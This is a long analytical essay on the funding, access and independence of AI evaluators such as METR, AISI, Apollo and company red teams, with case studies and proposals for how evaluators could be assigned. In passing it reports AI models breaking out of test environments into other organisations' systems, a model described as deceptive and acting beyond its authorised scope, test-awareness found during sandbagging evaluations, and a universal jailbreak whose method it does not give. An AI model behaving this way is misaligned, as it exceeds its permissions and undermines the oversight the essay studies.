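AI evaluators have indirect ties too, and researchers have begun to map them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, then looked up who funded that organisation. Of the 519 evaluations matched, an average of about seven per card, 68% were run by the AI company itself.

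The outside evaluations came from a small set of organisations that appear in several companies' cards. Some of these organisations had taken money from a company whose models they helped to evaluate. Much of their funding came from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some names would recur even if donors chose evaluators at random, so the researchers compared the actual funding with what chance would produce and found that the actual funding was significantly more concentrated.

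A count like this gives a short automated test the same weight as weeks of work by specialists. The companies also write the system cards, so the total omits any outside test a company chose not to mention.

Undisclosed ties are missing as well, because the researchers could only follow what evaluators and funders had published. Epoch AI, a research group that builds tests of AI ability, lists its paying clients in *Support Us* but notes that it may leave out engagements under $30,000. METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with the companies into six levels of confidentiality, and only the lowest is public (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Friendships and job applications are seldom listed anywhere. There must therefore be more ties than the map shows. The funding may still be less concentrated than it looks, since small donors are the most likely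 to go unrecorded.

### Government institutes

No company pays AISI's staff, but AI companies decide what AISI can test before release. Brundage and colleagues write that only a few developers currently take part in outside assessments, whether by governments or private groups, and that they do so voluntarily.

A company can also shape a test after agreeing to it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI supplied the malicious hacking requests, and AISI's experts tried to make the model answer them. They found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on all the requests. OpenAI's choice of requests evidently didn't prevent an adverse finding, but the test couldn't reveal weaknesses on other requests.

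In 2024 AISI published findings on five language models without naming them, so the findings could not cost any company sales. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained about the missing names in *HELM Safety*. By 2026 AISI was naming OpenAI's models in its headlines.

Some critics worry more about AISI's outlook than its access. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from inside the AI safety community, names AISI, METR and Apollo Research as the most notable evaluators in one social circle of people who worry about human extinction. AISI also helps fund METR. Because of these ties, reports of the same danger from AISI and METR count as somewhat less than two independent confirmations.

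AISI's dependence on the companies is more likely to limit what it can examine than to make it less willing to report faults. Its staff have no fees to lose by reporting a fault, but they can't examine models or records they don't have access to.

The American centre, CAISSI, has recently moved closer to the government. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story in which two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

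How this affects CAISI's verdicts depends on what the White House wants. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. A government that sees AI as a race with China could also want harsh findings about Chinese models and mild ones about American ones, which is a different bias from general sympathy with AI companies.

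So far the clearest change is that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress were already asking why in August, so the arrangements reported in the autumn may not be the cause. However, Reuters also reported a claim that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around April. Readers who don't know that CAISSI has stopped publishing may assume it has found no problems.

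CAISSI also has few resources. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months. These limits restrict how thoroughly it can look for problems, whatever its sympathies. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Such ties are hard to interpret, because the company may want better testing or a tester that feels grateful to it.

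Some government institutes cannot run the tests themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Such an institute may be neutral towards the companies but unable to check a result.

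### METR's money and its test for conflicts

METR is well funded even though it refuses company money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times CAISSI's annual budget. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. With so many sources of funding, METR can probably risk displeasing any one of them.

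The free model use that companies give it is harder to replace. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. The amount of free use can also affect the results. In one of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. An evaluator that ran out of tokens early would have made the model look safer than it was.

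METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers personal ties that a funding rule doesn't. METR tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, imagine publishing them, and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). METR says it reduces such conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

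A conflict of interest that raises an evaluator's threshold for reporting problems makes its warnings more trustworthy and its clean verdicts less so, as in the example of 100 systems. The test misses this difference because it treats trust as a single quantity. METR chooses its staff before it knows the verdict, so it has to worry that a conflict would make a clean verdict less trustworthy.

Another weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine what the reasonable outsider would think. They know and like their colleagues, so they may expect a stranger to trust them too.

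### Future access as leverage

METR has much more to fear from losing access to AI companies' models than from its donors. It lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, from GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, which was either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download and run. METR sometimes tests models independently after release, but none of its listed reports on American models came from such tests.

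The companies have promised little about future access. Many say in their safety frameworks that they use outside evaluators "where appropriate", according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% for having outsiders replicate its tests, because OpenAI commits to outside replication only if it judges it necessary. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that METR, Apollo and a similar group called Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

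Fear of losing access can make an evaluator require stronger evidence before it reports a problem, even if it has no sympathy for the company. Suppose a correct warning does as much good as a false one does harm. An evaluator that cares only about the public should then publish whenever a problem is more likely to be real than not. Now suppose that each warning has a one-in-five chance of leading the company to end the evaluator's access, and that this access would lead to three correct warnings in future. Publishing then loses an average of 0.6 future correct warnings, so it is worthwhile only when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.6, where p is the chance that the problem is real. This means p must be above 80%.

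Warnings from an evaluator that depends on an AI company for access deserve extra weight for the same reason as a sympathetic evaluator's, provided readers know how dependent it is. But a company is more likely to retaliate over a damaging report than a trivial one. If the risk of retaliation grows faster than the importance of the finding, the evaluator will withhold some of the most important warnings.

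The pressure can also affect evaluators before they have anything to report, when they decide not to ask for awkward records. Adan and colleagues cite Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's resources feel such pressure even when nobody explicitly censors them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how closely METR worked with AI companies. For this pilot assessment of the danger from rogue AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and much unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements where METR had to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

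METR nonetheless let any company withdraw silently before agreeing to release its information, and let companies redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR writes that its need for good working relationships influenced these terms and some of its later judgements. It had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

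METR's account of leaving out weakly supported criticism is direct evidence of a higher reporting threshold (premise 2). It isn't conclusive, because a neutral evaluator might also have dropped claims it couldn't defend. METR stands by its conclusions, and a higher threshold would suggest that the criticisms it published are well supported.

The redactions and the right to withdraw don't have this advantage. Companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims, which made the published case look weaker than the evidence behind it. If a company had withdrawn, its adverse findings would have gone unpublished, however strong they were, and the company with the worst results would have had the most reason to withdraw. Outsiders can't tell whether any company withdrew.

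But access also helps evaluators find problems. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, and Apollo would have had only this reassuring result if OpenAI had not also given it the model's reasoning. In 52% of these samples, the reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that the model knew it was in an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

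METR's ties therefore more plausibly raise its threshold for an adverse finding than make it search less for problems, at least while the companies keep cooperating. The effect should also vary with the finding. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results about a model's abilities can suit its developer, which can promote them by choosing whom to give access and what to feature in a system card. An evaluator may therefore risk little by reporting that a model is good at hacking, but have more reason to hesitate before reporting that a monitoring system is weak.

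### Evaluators who charge for their work

Apollo Research asks its clients to pay a fair market price. Its rules forbid payment that depends on the result. It takes no grants or investments outside its contracts from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo also keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated.

These rules prevent a company from buying a particular verdict, but they leave auditors hoping to be hired again, which is the incentive that spoiled the Gujarat audits. An Illinois law will soon make that incentive more common. From January 2028, it will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission outside audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developers will hire the auditors themselves, as the Gujarat plants did.

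Evaluators don't divide neatly by who pays them. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, for OpenAI. In 2026, OpenAI hired Epoch again to audit the test's data, and Google DeepMind paid Epoch to evaluate a mathematics system on FrontierMath. Epoch has also built a benchmark for METR, a non-profit that refuses company money but bought this work from a group that accepts it.

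Evaluators and their clients each have some control over what gets published. Apollo starts every new project at its strictest level of privacy and requires a reason to relax it, because some of its research could be dangerous if misused. It refuses work that would misrepresent its results. A client can still choose which results to include in its system card, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly sought much wider control over what outside evaluators publish.

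Fees can pay for more thorough testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator says that testing whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. He puts the price at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw and says he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead.

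But the client usually decides what the evaluator examines. A company that pays only for a test of hacking ability needn't fear what the evaluator would have found in its monitoring records. For paid evaluators, a narrower search is therefore a more plausible danger than softened findings, because the contract limits the search before there are any findings to soften. The hope of another contract may also raise the threshold for reporting a problem, as it seems to have done for underwriters' analysts.

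OpenAI gives a more favourable account of its own practice. It says it leaves testing open-ended and lets outside teams apply their own methods. It also asks those who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This request influences the tests, but it should make them more likely to reveal dangerous abilities, because a model with poor tools looks weaker than it is.

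### Company red teams

A company's own testers have the strongest ties to it. The company pays them, often partly in shares, and they work beside the people who build the models they test. They also have the most access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes deliberately attacking models and monitoring them during training and internal use by employees. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most outside evaluators have had no access to a company's live internal systems.

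Some dangers are visible only to people inside AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

Companies have a practical reason to search hard for some problems, because they may have to deal publicly with the consequences of a serious flaw they miss. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety tests help the company decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic also admits that its safety claims depend heavily on the choice of test. When it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone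 built".

Companies have less reason to examine harms that fall on other people. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 reports that companies released with their models to 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs. The companies' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on environmental impact. The study can't show whether the companies skipped the tests or withheld the results.

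Management must also approve a red team's findings before the public sees them. An engineer may think three signs of deception are enough for a warning, while the executive who approves the system card wants ten. Readers see only the findings that meet the executive's threshold. For dangerous abilities, then, a red team's ties to the company more plausibly raise the threshold for reporting than make the team search less. Similarly, Boeing's deputised employees knew of the test pilot's slow reaction, but the FAA did not. If management withholds findings because they are damaging, however strong the evidence, the findings it does release deserve no extra weight.

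### A network of donors, companies and evaluators

Bak-Coleman, an academic researcher, doubts that the outside evaluators would pass METR's own test. He was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, about the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. The letter says AI companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman looked into who runs and funds the Forum's members and drew the connections as a network.

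He reports that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help create evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley was also AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

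Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators "Cleaner Futures". He expects people to reply that some donors have given up their stakes in AI companies and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that independence depends partly on whether the public can believe in it.

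The network is good evidence that the ties exist, but weaker evidence that they affect verdicts, because it shows a donation, a board seat and a job someone left years ago in much the same way. In other industries, these kinds of ties had very different effects, and being hired by the firm under inspection did the most damage. The most distinctive part of Bak-Coleman's complaint is about donors who hold shares in the companies their grantees judge, and there is little research on that arrangement.

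The oil analogy also depends on the donors wanting mild verdicts. Many of these donors say they fear an AI catastrophe, which is why METR's critics disagree about which way it is biased. The organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is "by far" the largest funder in AI safety, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. METR doesn't name it among its donors, though its list ends with "many others".

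Bak-Coleman also applies METR's test to the funding of a whole field, though METR wrote it for conflicts among the staff on a particular assessment. Choosing someone else may resolve a staff conflict, but there is no such easy remedy for conflicts in a whole field's funding. His use of the test is still fair in one respect, because a reader deciding whether to trust METR has no reason to care which ties METR's policy was designed to cover.

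People usually defend these ties by saying that the field is small. Miles Brundage and colleagues name only four specialised private evaluators, METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, besides a few government agencies. Many of the people qualified to judge AI companies have worked at one. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before starting AVERI, which promotes outside audits. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes the conflict of interest in companies' tests of their own models, and also a similar practical problem, that good tests require information and skills that few people have.

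A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent evaluation is held back by the lack of a system that requires and rewards it, rather than by a shortage of talent. It argues that leading cybersecurity firms, the major audit firms and the existing evaluators already have much of the expertise. This seems right for security testing, which companies in many industries already buy. It is less convincing for judging whether a model hides its intentions, because most of the experience with that is inside the AI companies and the few groups they work with.

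Because the field is small, evaluators have a better excuse for sharing staff with AI companies than for sharing donors. They can't easily find an expert on AI deception who has never met anyone at OpenAI, but METR's list of foundation funders shows that they can raise money from people with no role in the companies.

Accountants at the large audit firms have fewer friends at AI companies than current AI evaluators do, but their firms depend on fees from the clients they audit. If AI companies hired these firms as evaluators, the firms would look more independent to the public than METR does but would have a stronger reason to be lenient.

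## What followed when evaluators reported problems in AI systems

An evaluator's closeness to a company might still be useful if it made people more likely to act on the evaluator's warnings. The most systematic record of such action is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on the most advanced AI models between March 2023 and August 2026.

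### Counting companies' responses

The researchers divided the reports into 1,120 separate findings and then narrowed them down:

- They classed 211 findings as adverse. Each was empirical, concerned a model or developer that readers could identify, and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of the AI companies' own published frameworks.
- Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
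- For 25 of the 179, they found what they call a specific and proportionate response from the company. For the other 154, or 86%, they found none.

Only specific measures counted as responses, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe the measure publicly and say that it was taken because of the finding.

If an institute privately tells a company about a hole in its safeguards and the company's engineers close it within a week, the study still records no response unless the company publicly reports the fix and credits the institute. Researchers who work from public documents can hardly avoid this, but companies may therefore have ignored far fewer than 86% of the serious findings. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding consistently and in ways outsiders can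 attribute and verify.

An evaluator mentioned in a company's public response did not necessarily cause that response. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Five days later, AISI reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described AISI's report alongside the company's own and listed changes the company had made over the previous month. Anthropic already had three incidents to deal with, so it might have made most of those changes even if AISI had published nothing.

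The study's headline figures don't show whether companies respond more often to evaluators who are close to them. The figures combine government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and exclude companies' own testers, who aren't third parties. Separating the results by type of organisation wouldn't be enough, because METR and Apollo would be in the same group even though METR refuses company money and Apollo charges for its work. Researchers would need to record each evaluator's ties to the company at the time of each report.

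Even then, 25 responses would be a small number to split between two groups. If close and distant evaluators each produced half of the 179 findings, one group would need about twice as many responses as the other, say 17 against 8, for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

A company's response is also a poor measure of whether it believes a finding. It may accept the finding but decide that the repair costs too much, or make a cheap repair to avoid arguing over a finding it doubts. Policymakers are closer to the audience described in the claim about sympathetic evaluators, since most of them can't repeat the tests. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

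Individual cases show more clearly who believed a warning and why they acted on it. The warnings in the four cases below came from a company's own staff, an evaluator with some inside access, a government institute, and an employee who left.

### OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other testing how it reported its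 own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

The tests persuaded the people who decide what OpenAI sells, and acting on the results was expensive. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the new version was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

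This is the strongest action in any of the four cases, but the credibility of a reluctant source explains little of it. OpenAI's managers could look at the test results themselves, so they didn't have to judge the evidence by who had reported it. The testers also worked for the people who could cancel the launch, whereas an outside evaluator with the same results could only have asked OpenAI to wait.

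Earlier that month, by contrast, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite the adverse results from AISI's simulations. AISI's separate report on them came out the same day as the news about GPT-6.1.

In both cases, OpenAI's decision matched its own tests, which had shown GPT-6 Astra behaving better than its predecessor and GPT-6.1 Astra behaving worse. OpenAI may trust its own staff more than AISI. It may also have doubted AISI's simulation, because the model often seemed to know that the scenario wasn't real. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, answered that the behaviour was still concerning because the model was uncertain whether the scenario was real and also attacked targets it had described as real.

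Outsiders had reasons to doubt OpenAI's motives too. Jackson gives the company credit but expects people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors. He replies that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and that OpenAI must have noticed. OpenAI confirmed the decision after a newspaper had reported it, so outsiders cannot be sure it would have volunteered its reasons.

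The decision was also largely a postponement. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults, and by December AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of how well that work had gone.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models several times in 2026, with different amounts of access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned revisions, and METR updated its review to account for them.

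Anthropic's response to the adverse verdict is documented and came quickly. But Anthropic was correcting an argument in a document, which is much less burdensome than delaying a model. METR could also check the correction by reading it, so both sides could settle the matter easily.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that there was little risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Its case rested on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards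 and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review judged the risk to be low but found problems with the evidence for that judgment. A reader who regards METR as friendly to Anthropic should discount the judgment and take the problems more seriously, which leaves that reader more worried than the overall verdict suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) put both findings into a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, but someone who wants a one-word answer will come away with "low". That answer may also not last, because an argument that rests on a model's limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

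METR had less access for this review than readers of its later work might assume. Jurkovic and colleagues read only the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Anthropic may have allowed the criticism to be published because it values openness, or because METR ended up agreeing with it, so the review did little harm.

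Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so the review may not explain the deeper access that METR had by November. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the promise and dismisses it, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A harsh report from METR might weaken the first objection, but it would not address the other two.

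METR used the deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but this time it also judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could make this criticism only because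 it had seen the private version.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on something it had to leave out.

A reluctant warning gains the most persuasiveness when readers see only the verdict, so redacting evidence should in theory make METR's warnings more persuasive to readers who think METR is friendly to Anthropic. But redaction also gives suspicious readers a reason to wonder what else is missing. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

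ABC News published *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. The headline suggests that the contrast with Amodei's calls for a slowdown attracted at least as much interest as METR's relationship with the company. Reporters would have had the same contrast to write about if a neutral evaluator had published the same numbers.

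Preparing to share transcripts with METR led Anthropic to improve its own search before METR reported anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts before disclosing three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A count of published findings would omit this effect because METR had made no finding.

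### AISI and the repaired safeguards of GPT-5.5

Before GPT-5.5 was released, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers it had brought in confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model to the public.

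AISI's finding apparently persuaded OpenAI, since the company says it changed the safeguards. AISI has no known leaning towards OpenAI that would make its warning sound reluctant. The warning could persuade without one because OpenAI's engineers could reproduce the flaw themselves and learned of it while they could still change the product. Whether the case would count as a response under the Belfer Center definition depends on how specifically OpenAI described the change and whether it credited AISI.

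A neutral evaluator had reported that the old safeguards failed but, unlike OpenAI, the public had only the word of OpenAI and the testers it had chosen that the new ones worked. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw remains, and that the evaluators are as accurate as those in the example of 100 AI systems. That chance would fall to 18% if the neutral evaluator reported no flaw, but only to 38% if the sympathetic evaluator did.

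A sympathetic evaluator is therefore poorly suited to confirming a repair, even if it is very convincing when it reports a fault. Transformer complained that the public couldn't tell whether GPT-5.5 was safe and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI, but it did not claim that the model was unsafe.

### A resignation and a reply from inside

After three years helping to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call their safety work fake. He thought that it was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI.

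The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hopkins (2026) reports in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that Coxon's post received 104 million views and that the Wall Street Journal covered it within hours. Few evaluation reports can have had such a large audience, but the view count doesn't measure how many readers believed the post. Some readers must have agreed with Coxon already, and others probably saw the post because people were arguing about it.

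Coxon gave up his job and left the industry, so it is hard to suspect him of saying what his employer wanted to hear. That addresses what the persuasion experiments call reporting bias, but not knowledge bias, because someone can make a real sacrifice for a mistaken belief. As with METR, readers may disagree about which side he favors.

Hubinger comes closer to reluctant testimony, since he still worked for the company he was criticising. However, Anthropic has always presented AI as dangerous and itself as the company that takes the danger seriously, so his estimate of the risk was not very surprising. His admission that the company had no plan was more damaging to it. Even so, neither he nor Coxon was reporting the result of an evaluation, and readers could check only their reasoning and their position.

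Within a week of the resignation, CNN reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) points out in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the talks had begun earlier, prompted by an essay that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published in July. The talks therefore did not start as a reaction to Coxon, despite the timing. Coxon may have made the companies more eager to finish them, but that is a guess.

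### Authority, access and timing

A close evaluator and a distant one never reported the same finding in any of these cases, so nobody can say how people would have reacted had it come from the other source. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to credibility.

| Source | Power to stop a release | What the source could see | When the warning came |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers, on GPT-6.1 Astra | Their own managers had it | The unreleased model | Before a planned launch |
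| METR in October, on Anthropic | None | The internal risk report | After Anthropic had built the models |
| AISI, on GPT-5.5 | None | The model, but not a full test of the final safeguards | Before launch |
| Coxon, on both companies | None | Three years of work inside them | At no particular launch |

The only warning that stopped a launch came from the people closest to the company, but they were also the only ones whose managers could cancel it, so closeness may not explain why the warning worked. If AISI had the legal power to hold back a model, its findings might stop launches even if the company found them no more convincing. METR's October review and Coxon's resignation, which had the least authority behind them, drew attention and argument, but no change can clearly be traced to them.

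Timing matters in a similar way. OpenAI could repair GPT-5.5 and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because customers didn't have either model yet. Once people depend on a model, withdrawing it is harder, so the same evidence is less likely to lead to action, whoever presents it.

The known cases are also a selected sample, because some agreements let a company withdraw, as the one for METR's pilot assessment did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that the public may then learn only that a review took place. Suppose a close evaluator makes ten adverse findings, and the company acts on three and blocks publication of four others. The public sees six findings, half of which led to action. If a government institute also made ten findings but published them all, and the company acted on three, the institute would seem much less influential, even though the company acted on the same number of findings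 from each evaluator.

Private repairs bias the sample in the opposite direction. An evaluator who works beside the engineers may mention a fault informally and see it fixed the same day, and a count like the Belfer Center's will include neither the fault nor the repair. A distant evaluator has fewer such conversations, so more of its influence is public. An outsider can't tell which of these two biases is larger without the companies' own records.

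## Rules meant to keep evaluators both credible and thorough

A rule for evaluators can affect both how thoroughly they look for problems and how much readers believe the problems they report, and it sometimes improves one at the expense of the other. Suppose a rule made the sympathetic evaluator in the 100-system example neutral. The evaluator would miss 4 dangerous systems instead of 12, but the chance that a system it warned about was dangerous would fall from 91% to 67%.

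An evaluator would avoid that loss by grading its findings as "severe" or "moderate", so rules that remove an evaluator's leaning work best alongside rules about what it publishes.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The most ambitious proposals would stop AI companies from hiring their own evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would assign and pay an evaluator for each job. A company could object if it documented a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement.

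This closely resembles the Gujarat trial, in which random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements made auditors far more truthful. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that an oversight body recheck a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

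Unlike in Gujarat, evaluators would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for accuracy, though good results in the rechecks would help them win later assignments. They would not earn more for finding more faults, because that incentive would replace a bias towards the company with one against it.

To strengthen scrutiny, Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator should be able to report insufficient evidence as a formal result when a company withholds information. Otherwise a company could improve its verdict by hiding records, because an evaluator that found nothing would have to clear the system.

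The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* makes a similar proposal. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, which would pay the fees if they joined. Joining would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to do it. The proposal also relies on government, and it notes that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A clearinghouse under political pressure could assign lenient auditors to favoured companies and harsh ones to the rest.

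Neither scheme exists yet for AI. Both should improve scrutiny, because an evaluator that doesn't need the company to rehire it is freer to look for problems that would embarrass the company. Its warnings would probably sound less reluctant, but the laboratory studies suggest they would be hardly less persuasive, since neutral sources persuaded people at least as well as reluctant ones.

### The Evaluator Forum's standard and letter

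Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which the evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, issued a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

SecureBio, a member of the Forum that tests whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, explains how it applies the standard:

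- It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and says in its public report if its access was inadequate.
- It accepts no payment that depends on the results, and discloses whether the company paid at all.
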